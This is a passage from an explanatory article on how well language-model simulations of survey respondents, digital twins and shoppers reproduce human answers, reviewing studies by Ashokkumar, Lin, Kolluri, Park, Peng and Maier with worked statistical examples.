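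An earlier test on a single large experiment had a similar result. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked 119 experts, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to forecast the findings of a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4's and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5's, so one model's accuracy is a poor guide to another's.

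People and models also seem to make partly different mistakes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the *Nature* study, notes that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Its estimates were about twice the real size, according to Bickley. The reason isn't clear. The model may overestimate because it processes every word of a message while many survey participants skim, or because it learned from a scientific literature in which striking effects are more likely to be published.

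### Why a ranking can survive wrong numbers

The simulation in the earlier pitch example got both scores wrong and still ranked the pitches correctly. To see why this can happen, suppose each simulated average is a straight-line function of the human one, $\bar{h}_m$:

$$\bar{s}_m = a + b\,\bar{h}_m$$

Here $a$ is a constant that is the same in every condition, and $b$ is how far the simulated average moves when the human average moves by one point. Subtracting the comparison condition gives

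$$\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_0 = (a + b\,\bar{h}_m) - (a + b\,\bar{h}_0) = b\,(\bar{h}_m - \bar{h}_0)$$

The constant $a$ has gone. Every effect is still multiplied by $b$, but if $b$ is positive this doesn't change their order. The following invented figures, for willingness to get a flu shot on a five-point scale, have $a = -2$ and $b = 2$:

| | Real average | Simulated average | Real effect | Simulated effect |
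|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.0 | 4.0 | | |
| Message A | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Message B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The simulated averages are each at least one point too high, but the simulation correctly favors B. In the pitch example, $b$ was 0.5.

A health agency could use the simulation to choose between these messages, but not to decide whether B is worth a million dollars, because that depends on the size of the effect.

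Researchers who use a simulation to plan a real experiment also need an accurate estimate of the effect's size, because the number of participants needed is proportional to one over the square of the expected effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 100 people per group. For an effect of 0.2, it needs about 400. If a simulation predicted 0.4 but the real effect was 0.2, a researcher who recruited 100 people per group would have only about a 29% chance of detecting it, and might conclude that a useful message doesn't work.

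### When subtraction doesn't help

The argument depends on $a$ being the same in every condition. If it isn't, the difference between the two values stays in the result:

$$\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_0 = b\,(\bar{h}_m - \bar{h}_0) + (a_m - a_0)$$

Suppose message A appeals to people's duty to protect their elderly neighbors, and the model tends not to portray anyone as indifferent to the elderly. If that adds 0.3 to the simulated answers for A alone, A's simulated effect rises to 0.5, above B's. An error of 0.3 might be tolerable in an estimate of public opinion, but here it is three times A's real effect. Because persuasive effects are often small, even a small difference in bias between conditions can reverse a ranking.

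The multiplier $b$ can also differ between groups, which matters to campaigns that want to know which message works on whom. Say a message moves Democrats and Republicans equally, by 0.2, but $b$ is 2 for simulated Democrats and 1 for simulated Republicans. The simulation would show effects of 0.4 and 0.2, and the campaign would wrongly aim the message at Democrats. When an effect depends on another factor, such as the reader's party, researchers call it an interaction. Models seem to be worse at predicting interactions than at predicting main effects. *The AI interviewer*, a study of AI-led interviews that also reviews this literature, describes work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to reproduce with human participants, so the gap may not be due entirely to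 the model.

In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups but, as Bickley reports, somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. In the Pew Research Center's tests, by contrast, simulated respondents were especially error-prone for Republicans. One possible explanation is that Pew was estimating levels of opinion, while the *Nature* study was predicting differences between experimental conditions. If a model's estimates for Republicans are off by the same amount in every condition, subtracting one condition from another removes the error, so the model could be poor at polling Republicans and still predict how they react to a message. The two projects also used different models and questions, which may account for the discrepancy instead.

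### Many messages with the same goal

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, up from nine megastudies and 346 effects in the preprint. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many interventions against the same outcome. One, for example, tested 25 ways to reduce hostility between American political parties. The correlations were lower than in the main set of experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

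This result is arguably more relevant to a campaign than the main correlation of 0.85, which pools effects from 70 experiments on different subjects. Some of those manipulations are obviously strong and others obviously weak, and telling them apart raises a forecaster's score. A campaign with twenty drafts of the same appeal has to distinguish between messages that probably all work about equally well.

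The correlation could fall for this reason alone, even if the model's predictions were no less accurate. Let $\sigma_h$ be the spread of the real effects and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the model's errors, after correcting for the multiplier $b$. If the errors are unrelated to the effects, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

At a correlation of 0.85, the prediction errors are about 0.62 times as spread out as the real effects. If the errors stayed the same but the effects were half as spread out, the correlation would be 0.63. With a third of the spread, it would be 0.47. These calculations are illustrative and don't come from the megastudies, but they suggest that the correlation would be lower than 0.85 for similar drafts, whose effects probably differ less.

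The experts did no better, which still counts in the model's favor. An organization that would otherwise ask its staff to choose among twenty drafts probably loses little by asking a model as well. It might use both to cut the list to five, then test those five on real people.

### When the message changes the simulated person

Random assignment ensures that the people who read message A are, on average, like the people who read message B. A simulation seems to match the readers even more closely, because the same persona can read both messages. But in *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the simulated people may no longer be the same by the time they answer, a problem the researchers call user drift.

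A persona like "a 30-year-old man" leaves nearly everything about the man open, and the model fills the gaps using whatever else is in the prompt, including the message. Lin and colleagues give the example of two AI health coaches, one of which talks about exercise in more technical terms. The model may portray the man talking to the technical coach as a serious athlete and the man talking to the other as less active. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

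Language models pick up this habit from ordinary text, in which people choose what to read and whom to talk to. A person reading an argument for tighter borders is more likely than average to be conservative already, so the argument is a clue about the reader. Let $L$ be the traits in the persona, $X$ the person's full set of traits, $A$ the message and $Y$ the answer. The simulation's average answer to message $a$ is

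$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \int E[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A=a, L)\, dX$$

The last factor, the mix of people the model portrays, depends on the message. In a randomized experiment, it would be $P(X \mid L)$, the same mix whichever message people read.

An invented example shows how this can create an effect from nothing. Suppose 80% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats call illegal immigration a high priority, and neither of two messages changes anyone's mind. After a message about national security, the model portrays 60% of its respondents as Republicans and 40% as Democrats. After a message about immigrants' contribution to the economy, it does the reverse. The simulated share calling the issue a high priority is then 60% after the first message (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30) and 50% after the second. The simulation shows a 10-point effect when the real one is zero. In general,

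$$\tau_{\text{true}} = \tau_{\text{observed}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the part of the difference that comes only from the change in who is answering. It can be positive or negative, so drift can hide a real effect as well as exaggerate it.

### Checking for drift

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated people about traits that the message shouldn't change, such as race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call measures like these negative control outcomes. If more of the simulated readers are white after one message than after the other, the message has changed who the model is portraying. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation so one answer can't influence another.

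The study tested this on six models in three settings. In the survey setting, simulated people read one of two messages about immigration, similar to those in the example above, and then rated how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two settings, they chatted with a recommendation assistant instructed to be positive or negative about a book or film. Most models were run 30 times on each of 100 personas, which specified only age and sex.

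The simulated populations differed substantially between conditions in most of these tests. In the film setting, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift. Lin and colleagues attribute this to those models being worse at inferring a person from context. If they are right, drift would get worse as models improve. But one of the two, Gemma-3-4B, showed the most drift in the survey setting, so the evidence is mixed.

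Some of the survey controls are also weaker than race or citizenship. One is how much priority people think the government should give to dealing with terrorism, which a message that mentions national security might really change.

The researchers propose specifying more of the person's traits in advance. They ask the simulated people a further question after each message, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona for both conditions and rerun the experiment. In the survey setting, adding region, income, education and marital status, which are standard details in simulated samples, at first made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion helped, as did details closer to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then stabilized. The remedy was less reliable in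 the conversations with the assistant, where drift in some models hardly changed.

Lin and colleagues didn't run the same experiments on people, so it's unclear whether the adjusted effects were closer to the truth. The *Nature* study did have human results to compare with, and drift evidently didn't ruin GPT-4's rankings there, but drift might help explain why the effects it predicted were too large. People who choose to read a persuasive message often agree with it already, so a model that portrays such readers will make the message look more persuasive than it is.

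### Training on past experiments

The simulations described so far in this section used models that had not been trained for the task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead created the Socrates models by fine-tuning two small open models, which means continuing their training on examples of the task. The dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all from a US program that runs survey experiments on nationally representative samples. The models learn to produce each participant's actual answer from the participant's demographic profile, the text they read and the question.

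An AI agent assembled the dataset without manual correction. It attempted 321 studies, and a study counted as a success if the agent's code ran and produced output. Some of the 210 studies may therefore contain mismatched texts or answers, which would be more likely to lower the models' scores than to raise them.

The main test used 170 studies for training and the other 40 for evaluation. Kolluri and colleagues rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1. They compared the simulated and human answers in each condition using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

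| | Distance from human answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Assuming every answer is equally likely | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five people's answers to a similar question | 0.161 |
| Socrates (Qwen2.5-14B after training) | 0.151 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.125 |

Socrates improved on its own base model by 26% and beat GPT-4o by 13%. The abstract in the published conference proceedings by Kolluri and colleagues gives 36% and 15%, but the results table in the preprint supports the lower figures. The larger gain is over a base model that did no better than assuming every answer was equally likely. The advantage over GPT-4o falls to about 6% when GPT-4o has five example answers in its prompt, which is still respectable for a 14-billion-parameter model that a university lab can run itself. Training also narrowed the gap between the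 best and worst predicted demographic groups by 10.6% in the smaller of the two models.

Consistent with the trade-off described earlier, Socrates matched the population better but predicted individuals less accurately, with its accuracy on individual answers falling from 72.9% to 69.5%. Training the model instead to distinguish different people's answers raised individual accuracy to 74.0% but improved the predicted distributions less.

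These figures don't show whether Socrates is better at picking the most effective message. The distance measures how well the model reproduces the answers within a condition, and most of what shapes those answers is unrelated to the message. If a message moves everyone up by 3% of the scale, it shifts the distribution by only 0.03, a fifth of Socrates's remaining error. A model could therefore improve a lot on this measure by learning how Americans use a seven-point scale. To show that fine-tuning helps predict which messages persuade people, researchers would have to correlate the simulated effects with the real ones, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did.

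The same caution applies to the most impressive result. When Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on three quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, the distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. But the training data included answers that people in the same study gave to the same questions after reading other texts. If the texts made little difference, repeating those answers would also score well. Comparing the model with that simple strategy would show how much it had learned about the texts themselves.

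### From survey answers to behavior

Most of this evidence comes from Americans who read a short text and answered a question about it. Outside a survey, an advertisement on a phone has to compete for attention, and a person who feels more willing to vote after reading a message may still stay home. SocSci210 covers only studies with US samples and closed questions, and Bickley limits his praise for GPT-4 to text-based US survey experiments like those Ashokkumar and colleagues used. He expects larger problems with emerging issues and with communities that are poorly represented in online text.

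Some evidence comes from field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues, whose system predicted outcomes with about 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments in economics. This is encouraging, but published experiments often produce the results their designers hoped for, so always predicting success might also give high accuracy. Some of the results may also have been in the model's training data.

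Ashokkumar and colleagues evaluated several practical uses, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and spotting published effects that need replication. They also tested a harmful one, asking whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages and still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. Blocking requests to write such messages wouldn't prevent this, because the user only has to ask how a typical reader would respond to each post.

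## Digital twins built from one person's own answers

Digital twins built from a person's own answers are meant to predict how that person will react, unlike the profile-based twins that Pew and Morris and colleagues tested. A campaign can pick the better of two messages without knowing how any one voter will react.

Two large studies of digital twins seem to disagree. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that twins built from interviews predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated them two weeks later, compared with about 70% for twins built from thinner profiles. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins and the people they were based on. The two teams measured accuracy differently, which explains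 only part of the disagreement.

### How each team built and scored its twins

Park and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, which asks people about their lives, and chose its own follow-up questions. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) as the person interviewed would.

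The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and repeated 81.25% of their answers. The interview-based twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the normalized accuracy of 85%. On the same measure, twins based on demographics scored 71% and those based on a short self-description scored 70%.

Peng and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from about 2,000 Americans who each spent nearly two and a half hours on more than 500 questions. The questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biased thinking. To build each digital twin, the researchers put all of that person's answers into the prompt for GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. They had preregistered 164 outcomes,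 such as how likely people were to share a headline or apply for a job.

Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between twin and person}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one point out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Another measure is the correlation, for each outcome, between the twins' answers and the real people's.

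### High accuracy without telling people apart

Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question. If all 100 twins answer yes, they are 80% accurate, but their answers don't distinguish one person from another. The correlation between twins and people is then undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero. If 20 of the twins answer no instead, and 10 of those are right, accuracy is still 80%, from 70 correct yeses and 10 correct noes, but the correlation is 0.375.

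Dividing the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency makes useless twins look even better. If people repeat 90% of their answers, twins that always say yes and are right 80% of the time have a normalized accuracy of 89%.

The Columbia results show a similar pattern:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
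| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly above the 0.734 of a model that knows nothing about the person, while random answers get 0.629. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that an earlier test of twins from the same dataset found an accuracy of 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own consistency. That 88% is slightly better than Park and colleagues' 85%. So twins from one dataset can look successful when judged by normalized accuracy but disappointing when judged by correlation.

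Park and colleagues report much higher correlations too, but Peng and colleagues point out that these are calculated across each person's answers to different questions, instead of across different people's answers to the same question. A model can therefore score well by predicting the common answer to each question, as it could if the questions were pooled. In a revised analysis released in November 2026, Park and colleagues predicted five personality traits. Twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with the participants, but their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone.

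### What the scoring can't explain

Interviews clearly made Park and colleagues' twins more accurate. Common answers don't explain this gain, since they should have inflated the scores of twins with thin profiles as well. In the revised analysis, which used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy on the GSS rose from 60.4% with demographics alone to 69.4% with interviews, and to 72.8% with interviews and surveys combined. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. In the Columbia studies, using the full set of answers instead of demographics alone raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

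The questions probably explain most of the remaining difference. The GSS asks about work, religion, politics and family, which people also talk about in a two-hour interview about their lives. Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten during their interviews and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues had complained that the original result was hard to judge without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The revised analysis excludes 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, so the remaining advantage doesn't come from asking people the same thing twice.

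The Columbia studies covered less familiar topics, including resort fees and blockchain certificates for luxury sweaters. A person's scores on 19 personality tests may help very little in predicting what they think of such a certificate.

Park and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The extra information didn't help the twins predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.29 for those with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. On these decisions, which the interviews hadn't covered, the twins gained no more accuracy from personal data than the Columbia twins did.

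The format of the input seems to matter less. In 2024, interview-based twins beat survey-based ones by 85% to 76%, but the two were practically tied in the revised analysis. Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript only reduced GSS accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. Relevance matters more than length, and Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth collecting to predict how people exercise.

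Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Turning off the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers raised the correlation to 0.23, the highest of any setup they tested.

They also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same personal data plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, and it needed answers from about 180 people to match the 0.20 that the twins reached without any. Because XGBoost didn't do much better even with hundreds of real answers, the twins' result looks less like a failure of language models. The 500 questions may not contain much information about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar situation.

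### What the personal data added

Giving the model the person's full set of answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over the bare model. On a seven-point scale, that moves the average prediction less than a tenth of a point closer to the person's real answer. Nearly all of the gain came from the 14 demographic facts.

Correlation improved more, from 0.080 to 0.197, and nearly half of the gain came from information beyond demographics. The bare model scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might both say 3, while twins with full data say 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the twins with full data show which person feels less in control.

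That could be slightly useful to a company deciding whom to contact first. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins rank two random people correctly about 56% of the time.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five ways in which the twins differed systematically from people. They call the first insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too similar to each other. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, nearly all the twins reported that their father's education ended with high school.

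The second is stereotyping. For instance, the twins with full data exaggerated how much liberal participants supported regulating hidden fees. Across all outcomes, these twins' answers differed from those of demographic twins by an average of 13% of the scale, and from those of the real people by 25%. This comparison is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because even fairly good twins might be closer to each other than to people. Both sets of twins run on the same model and share its errors, while real people's answers contain some randomness that no twin could predict.

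Still, twins can pass a test of this kind. Park and colleagues' best twins agreed with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than they agreed with a prediction based only on demographics and politics.

Twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. On the GSS, Park and colleagues found that accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups for demographic twins, but by only 2.7 points for twins built from interviews and surveys. The consistency of people's own answers differed by 3.5 points between education groups, which may explain some of the bias in the Columbia results.

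Peng and colleagues use "ideological biases" mostly to mean that the twins were too positive about both people and technology, not that they favored one party. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare and more comfortable with algorithms that screen job applicants. They also tended to give socially desirable answers. Park and colleagues tested 92 GSS questions related to ideology and found almost no political lean. Demographic twins were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and the best twins were 0.01 too conservative.

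Overall, 71% of the twins agreed to be organ donors, compared with 59% of the people, but the gap depended on the default. In one version of the experiment, participants were told that they were already donors unless they opted out, and 88% of the twins and 61% of the people stayed registered. In the other version, participants had to opt in. If the two groups were about equal in size, only around 54% of the twins did so, slightly fewer than the people. The twins' higher overall rate therefore reflects a famous result, published in *Science* in 2003, that people tend to stick with the default, rather than greater generosity in general.

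This makes the name of the last distortion, hyper-rationality, a little misleading. Twins did behave like unusually well-informed people on some tasks. They knew what obscure hotel and ticket fees were for and, unlike people, didn't fall for a decoy product that made another option look better. But a purely rational twin would also ignore the default in the organ donation question. When Peng and colleagues tested defaults with a less familiar choice between energy suppliers, the default had a clear effect on people but no significant effect on the twins.

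The twins may be better described as giving textbook answers. They gave the correct answer if there was one, and the well-known biased answer in famous experiments. In another study, some participants rated the accuracy of a few headlines before saying which entertaining stories they would share. Earlier research on political news had found that rating accuracy first makes people favor true stories. It increased the twins' preference for true stories over false ones by 0.61 points on a six-point scale, but real people's preference by only 0.05 points. A company testing this accuracy reminder on twins would have expected it to work on real people.

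### Attempts to make better twins

Researchers have tried giving models longer histories, organizing the data differently and training models on human answers. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues used the LISS panel, a Dutch survey that questions the same households every year. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on answers given after the models' training cutoffs. The personas helped the models match the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable traits and values, but the models still had limited success predicting individuals' answers.

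The same problem arises when models predict personality from people's writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to typical scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only on some traits.

Two other projects work with the 500 answers in Twin-2K-500. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts them into a person's background, way of making decisions and preferences, and tests this on 100 people with two small models. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tries to learn which past answers matter for each new question, and in which direction. Its final test covers only 30 people and 20 products. The approach makes sense because a person's answers about spending are more relevant to a purchase than their vocabulary test scores. But XGBoost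 could also learn which answers mattered, and it still didn't reach a correlation of 0.29 on the Columbia outcomes, so reorganizing the same data may not improve predictions much.

Fine-tuning has produced the best result so far. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It reached 75.2% accuracy on the GSS, compared with 72.8% for the best prompted twins and 79.5% for people repeating their own answers. But this method requires real people to answer the target questions first, which users of twins often hope to avoid. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500 without any data from their new studies, it did no better than the ordinary version.

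In the economic games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model had an average error of 0.24, lower than that of any prompted twin, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, like the hypothetical twins that always say yes.

### Who is selling twins

Park and his co-authors Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein founded Simile, the start-up whose simulated consumers CVS Health used. Another co-author, Robb Willer, holds equity in it. They disclose this in the revised paper and say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed. They revised the paper after the company was founded. Participants consented only to academic use, so Simile can't sell twins of them.

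Peng and colleagues declare no competing interests. Columbia Business School's AI in Business Initiative partly funded their work, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Several of them had helped create Twin-2K-500, so they had some reason to hope twins would work.

The polling company Gallup is also studying the method. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter announced a partnership with Simile in 2026 and said that Gallup would independently validate the simulated responses. Gallup doesn't intend them to replace work that needs a proper random sample, according to a quote in techyes' *Polling firm gallup is starting to look into the potential*. Simile already advertises a platform based on Gallup's panel as "empirically validated". Gallup is Simile's partner and has a commercial interest in the outcome, though its researchers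 may well be rigorous.

Evidence from Park and colleagues' interviews also may not apply to commercial twins. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, collecting the same data for 400,000 people, the number of simulated consumers CVS used, would cost $24 million in payments alone. Many companies would rather use data they already have, such as loyalty-card records and old customer surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research has lacked tests of twins built from such data. Anyone buying twins should ask for the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones on questions like their own, and how much of it remains when the model gets only demographics.

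## Simulated shoppers and focus groups

Before making and launching a new product, a company usually describes it to a few hundred people and asks how likely they are to buy it. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested whether simulated shoppers could replace these people. The researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive, which makes toothpaste and soap, and PyMC Labs, a data science consultancy.

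The researchers had 57 surveys, each about one proposed personal care product, with 9,300 American participants in total. Participants saw a slide describing the product and rated how likely they were to buy it from 1 to 5. For each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash the person's known demographics, such as age and income, and showed it the same slide. Ranking the products was difficult because people liked nearly all of them. The average rating was 4.0, and the standard deviation between products was no more than 0.2.

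### Why asking for a number fails

When the researchers asked for a number directly, both models usually answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. GPT-4o's average was about 3.0, a full point below the human average, which is the opposite of positivity bias.

To measure the mismatch, Maier and colleagues compared the shares of people and simulated shoppers who answered at or below each point on the scale. They subtracted the largest gap from 1 to get a similarity score. For example, if 25% of people and 99% of simulated shoppers answer 3 or lower, and that is the largest gap, the gap is 0.74 and the similarity is 0.26. GPT-4o's average similarity was 0.26.

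The occasional 2s and 4s still tended to go to the right products, so the simulation ranked them fairly well. When the researchers encouraged the models to use the top of the scale more, the spread of answers became more realistic but the ranking got worse.

### Turning a comment into a rating

Maier and colleagues' alternative, semantic similarity rating, replaces the numerical answer with a short comment from the simulated shopper, such as "I'd probably buy it, but it's a bit expensive." An embedding model then converts the comment into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale from very unlikely to buy to very likely to buy. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are.

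All the anchors are about buying something, so the five similarities tend to be close together. To bring out the differences, the method subtracts the lowest similarity from each of them and then divides by the total. If $\gamma_r$ is the comment's similarity to the anchor for rating $r$, the probability of that rating is

$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

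With invented similarities for the comment above, the calculation looks like this:

| Rating | Similarity to anchor | After subtracting 0.50 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 32% |

The average rating is 3.96. Without the subtraction, every rating would have a probability between 17% and 23%, and the average would be 3.16. The researchers repeated the calculation with six sets of anchors and averaged the results, first for each shopper and then over the whole survey. This raised GPT-4o's similarity to the human answers from 0.26 to 0.88.

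Some of that improvement comes from the arithmetic that converts comments into ratings. If 200 simulated shoppers all wrote the same comment, the survey would still show 8% of them choosing a rating of 2 and 32% choosing 5. A realistic distribution of ratings is therefore not evidence that simulated shoppers differ from each other as real ones do.

### What "90% of human test-retest reliability" means

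The study's best-known result is that semantic similarity rating achieved 90% of human test-retest reliability. This figure is about ranking products. Nobody took the survey twice, so the researchers estimated the ceiling from random halves of each survey's participants, as in the Baltimore study. The 90% is the simulation's correlation with people's average ratings, divided by the correlation between the two halves:

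$$\text{attainment} = \frac{r(\text{simulation, half of the people})}{r(\text{one half of the people, the other half})}$$

The correlation between the simulated and human averages was 0.72 before this adjustment. If the averages follow a bell curve, a simulation with that correlation ranks two randomly chosen products correctly about 76% of the time.

A perfect simulation would score above 100%, so one that scores 90% is less than nine tenths of the way to perfect. Suppose the two halves of the human sample correlate at 0.75. Both contain sampling noise, so a simulation that gave the true average for every product would correlate better with either half than the halves do with each other, at $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. Dividing that by 0.75 gives a score of about 115%.

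Semantic similarity rating has a clear advantage in the distribution of answers, but it may not be necessary for ranking alone. When GPT-4o was given a text description instead of the slide, asking for a number scored 90% and semantic similarity rating scored 83%. With the slide, asking for a number scored 82% and semantic similarity rating scored 90%.

GPT-4o seemed to use the details of each product. An ordinary statistical model, trained on half of the surveys, predicted ratings in the other half from demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. It reached only 65%, compared with 88% for semantic similarity rating. But Maier and colleagues adjusted the anchor statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on other surveys.

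### A panel that looks right and ranks badly

One of the study's experiments shows how a company could choose the wrong simulation. When the researchers removed all demographic information from Gemini's prompt, its answers looked more like the human ones, with a similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.80 for the full personas. The average rating was also almost exactly right.

However, the panel ranked the products little better than chance. Attainment fell from 91% to 16%, and the correlation with the human averages was only 0.14. Gemini gave nearly every product about a 4, which is roughly what people do, but its ratings didn't reflect which products people liked slightly more. A company that checked only the average and the distribution would still have preferred this panel.

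Part of the failure came from converting the comments to numbers. When the researchers had a second copy of Gemini read the same comments and rate them, attainment was 64%, so the comments contained information that the anchors missed. That was still well below the 92% reached with demographics, which can give a persona a reason to turn down a product, such as a tight budget when a body wash is expensive. Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona is more positive in general and makes too little use of the product description.

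### The case for early screening

Maier and colleagues propose testing many ideas on simulated shoppers and paying for human panels only for the most promising. A correlation of 0.72 is high enough to make this attractive. Suppose a company simulates reactions to 20 products and drops the worst ten. If the averages follow a bell curve, the ten it keeps would include the product people like best about 95% of the time. If it kept only five, they would include that product about 80% of the time. With the simulated panel that had no demographics, even keeping ten would retain the best product only about 60% of the time.

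Simulated shoppers also give more detailed comments than survey participants. People who were asked what they liked about a product often wrote only something like "It's good." One simulated shopper doubted a product's "microbiome" claims, and others wanted to know about side effects. A design team can use such comments as a list of possible objections, much as it would use early customer interviews. But the researchers compared only how informative the two sets of comments were and didn't check whether real customers had the same objections. A team that redesigned a product around these comments might therefore be fixing a problem that few customers have.

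Simulated shoppers also rated unappealing products lower than people did, so their average ratings varied more from product to product. The researchers see this as an advantage because it makes differences easier to spot. It could equally be the same exaggeration of effects seen in message experiments, and only sales figures could show which explanation is right.

There is less reason to trust simulations about which customers to target. The simulated shoppers reproduced the effects of age and income on purchase intent fairly well, but not those of gender or region. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on survey questions about social attitudes and values. The models made the gaps between demographic groups two to four times too large. A team using them to find the most favorable group would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases. The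 questions weren't about products, but the same mistake in marketing would lead a company to target the wrong customers.

### Simulated customers and real purchases

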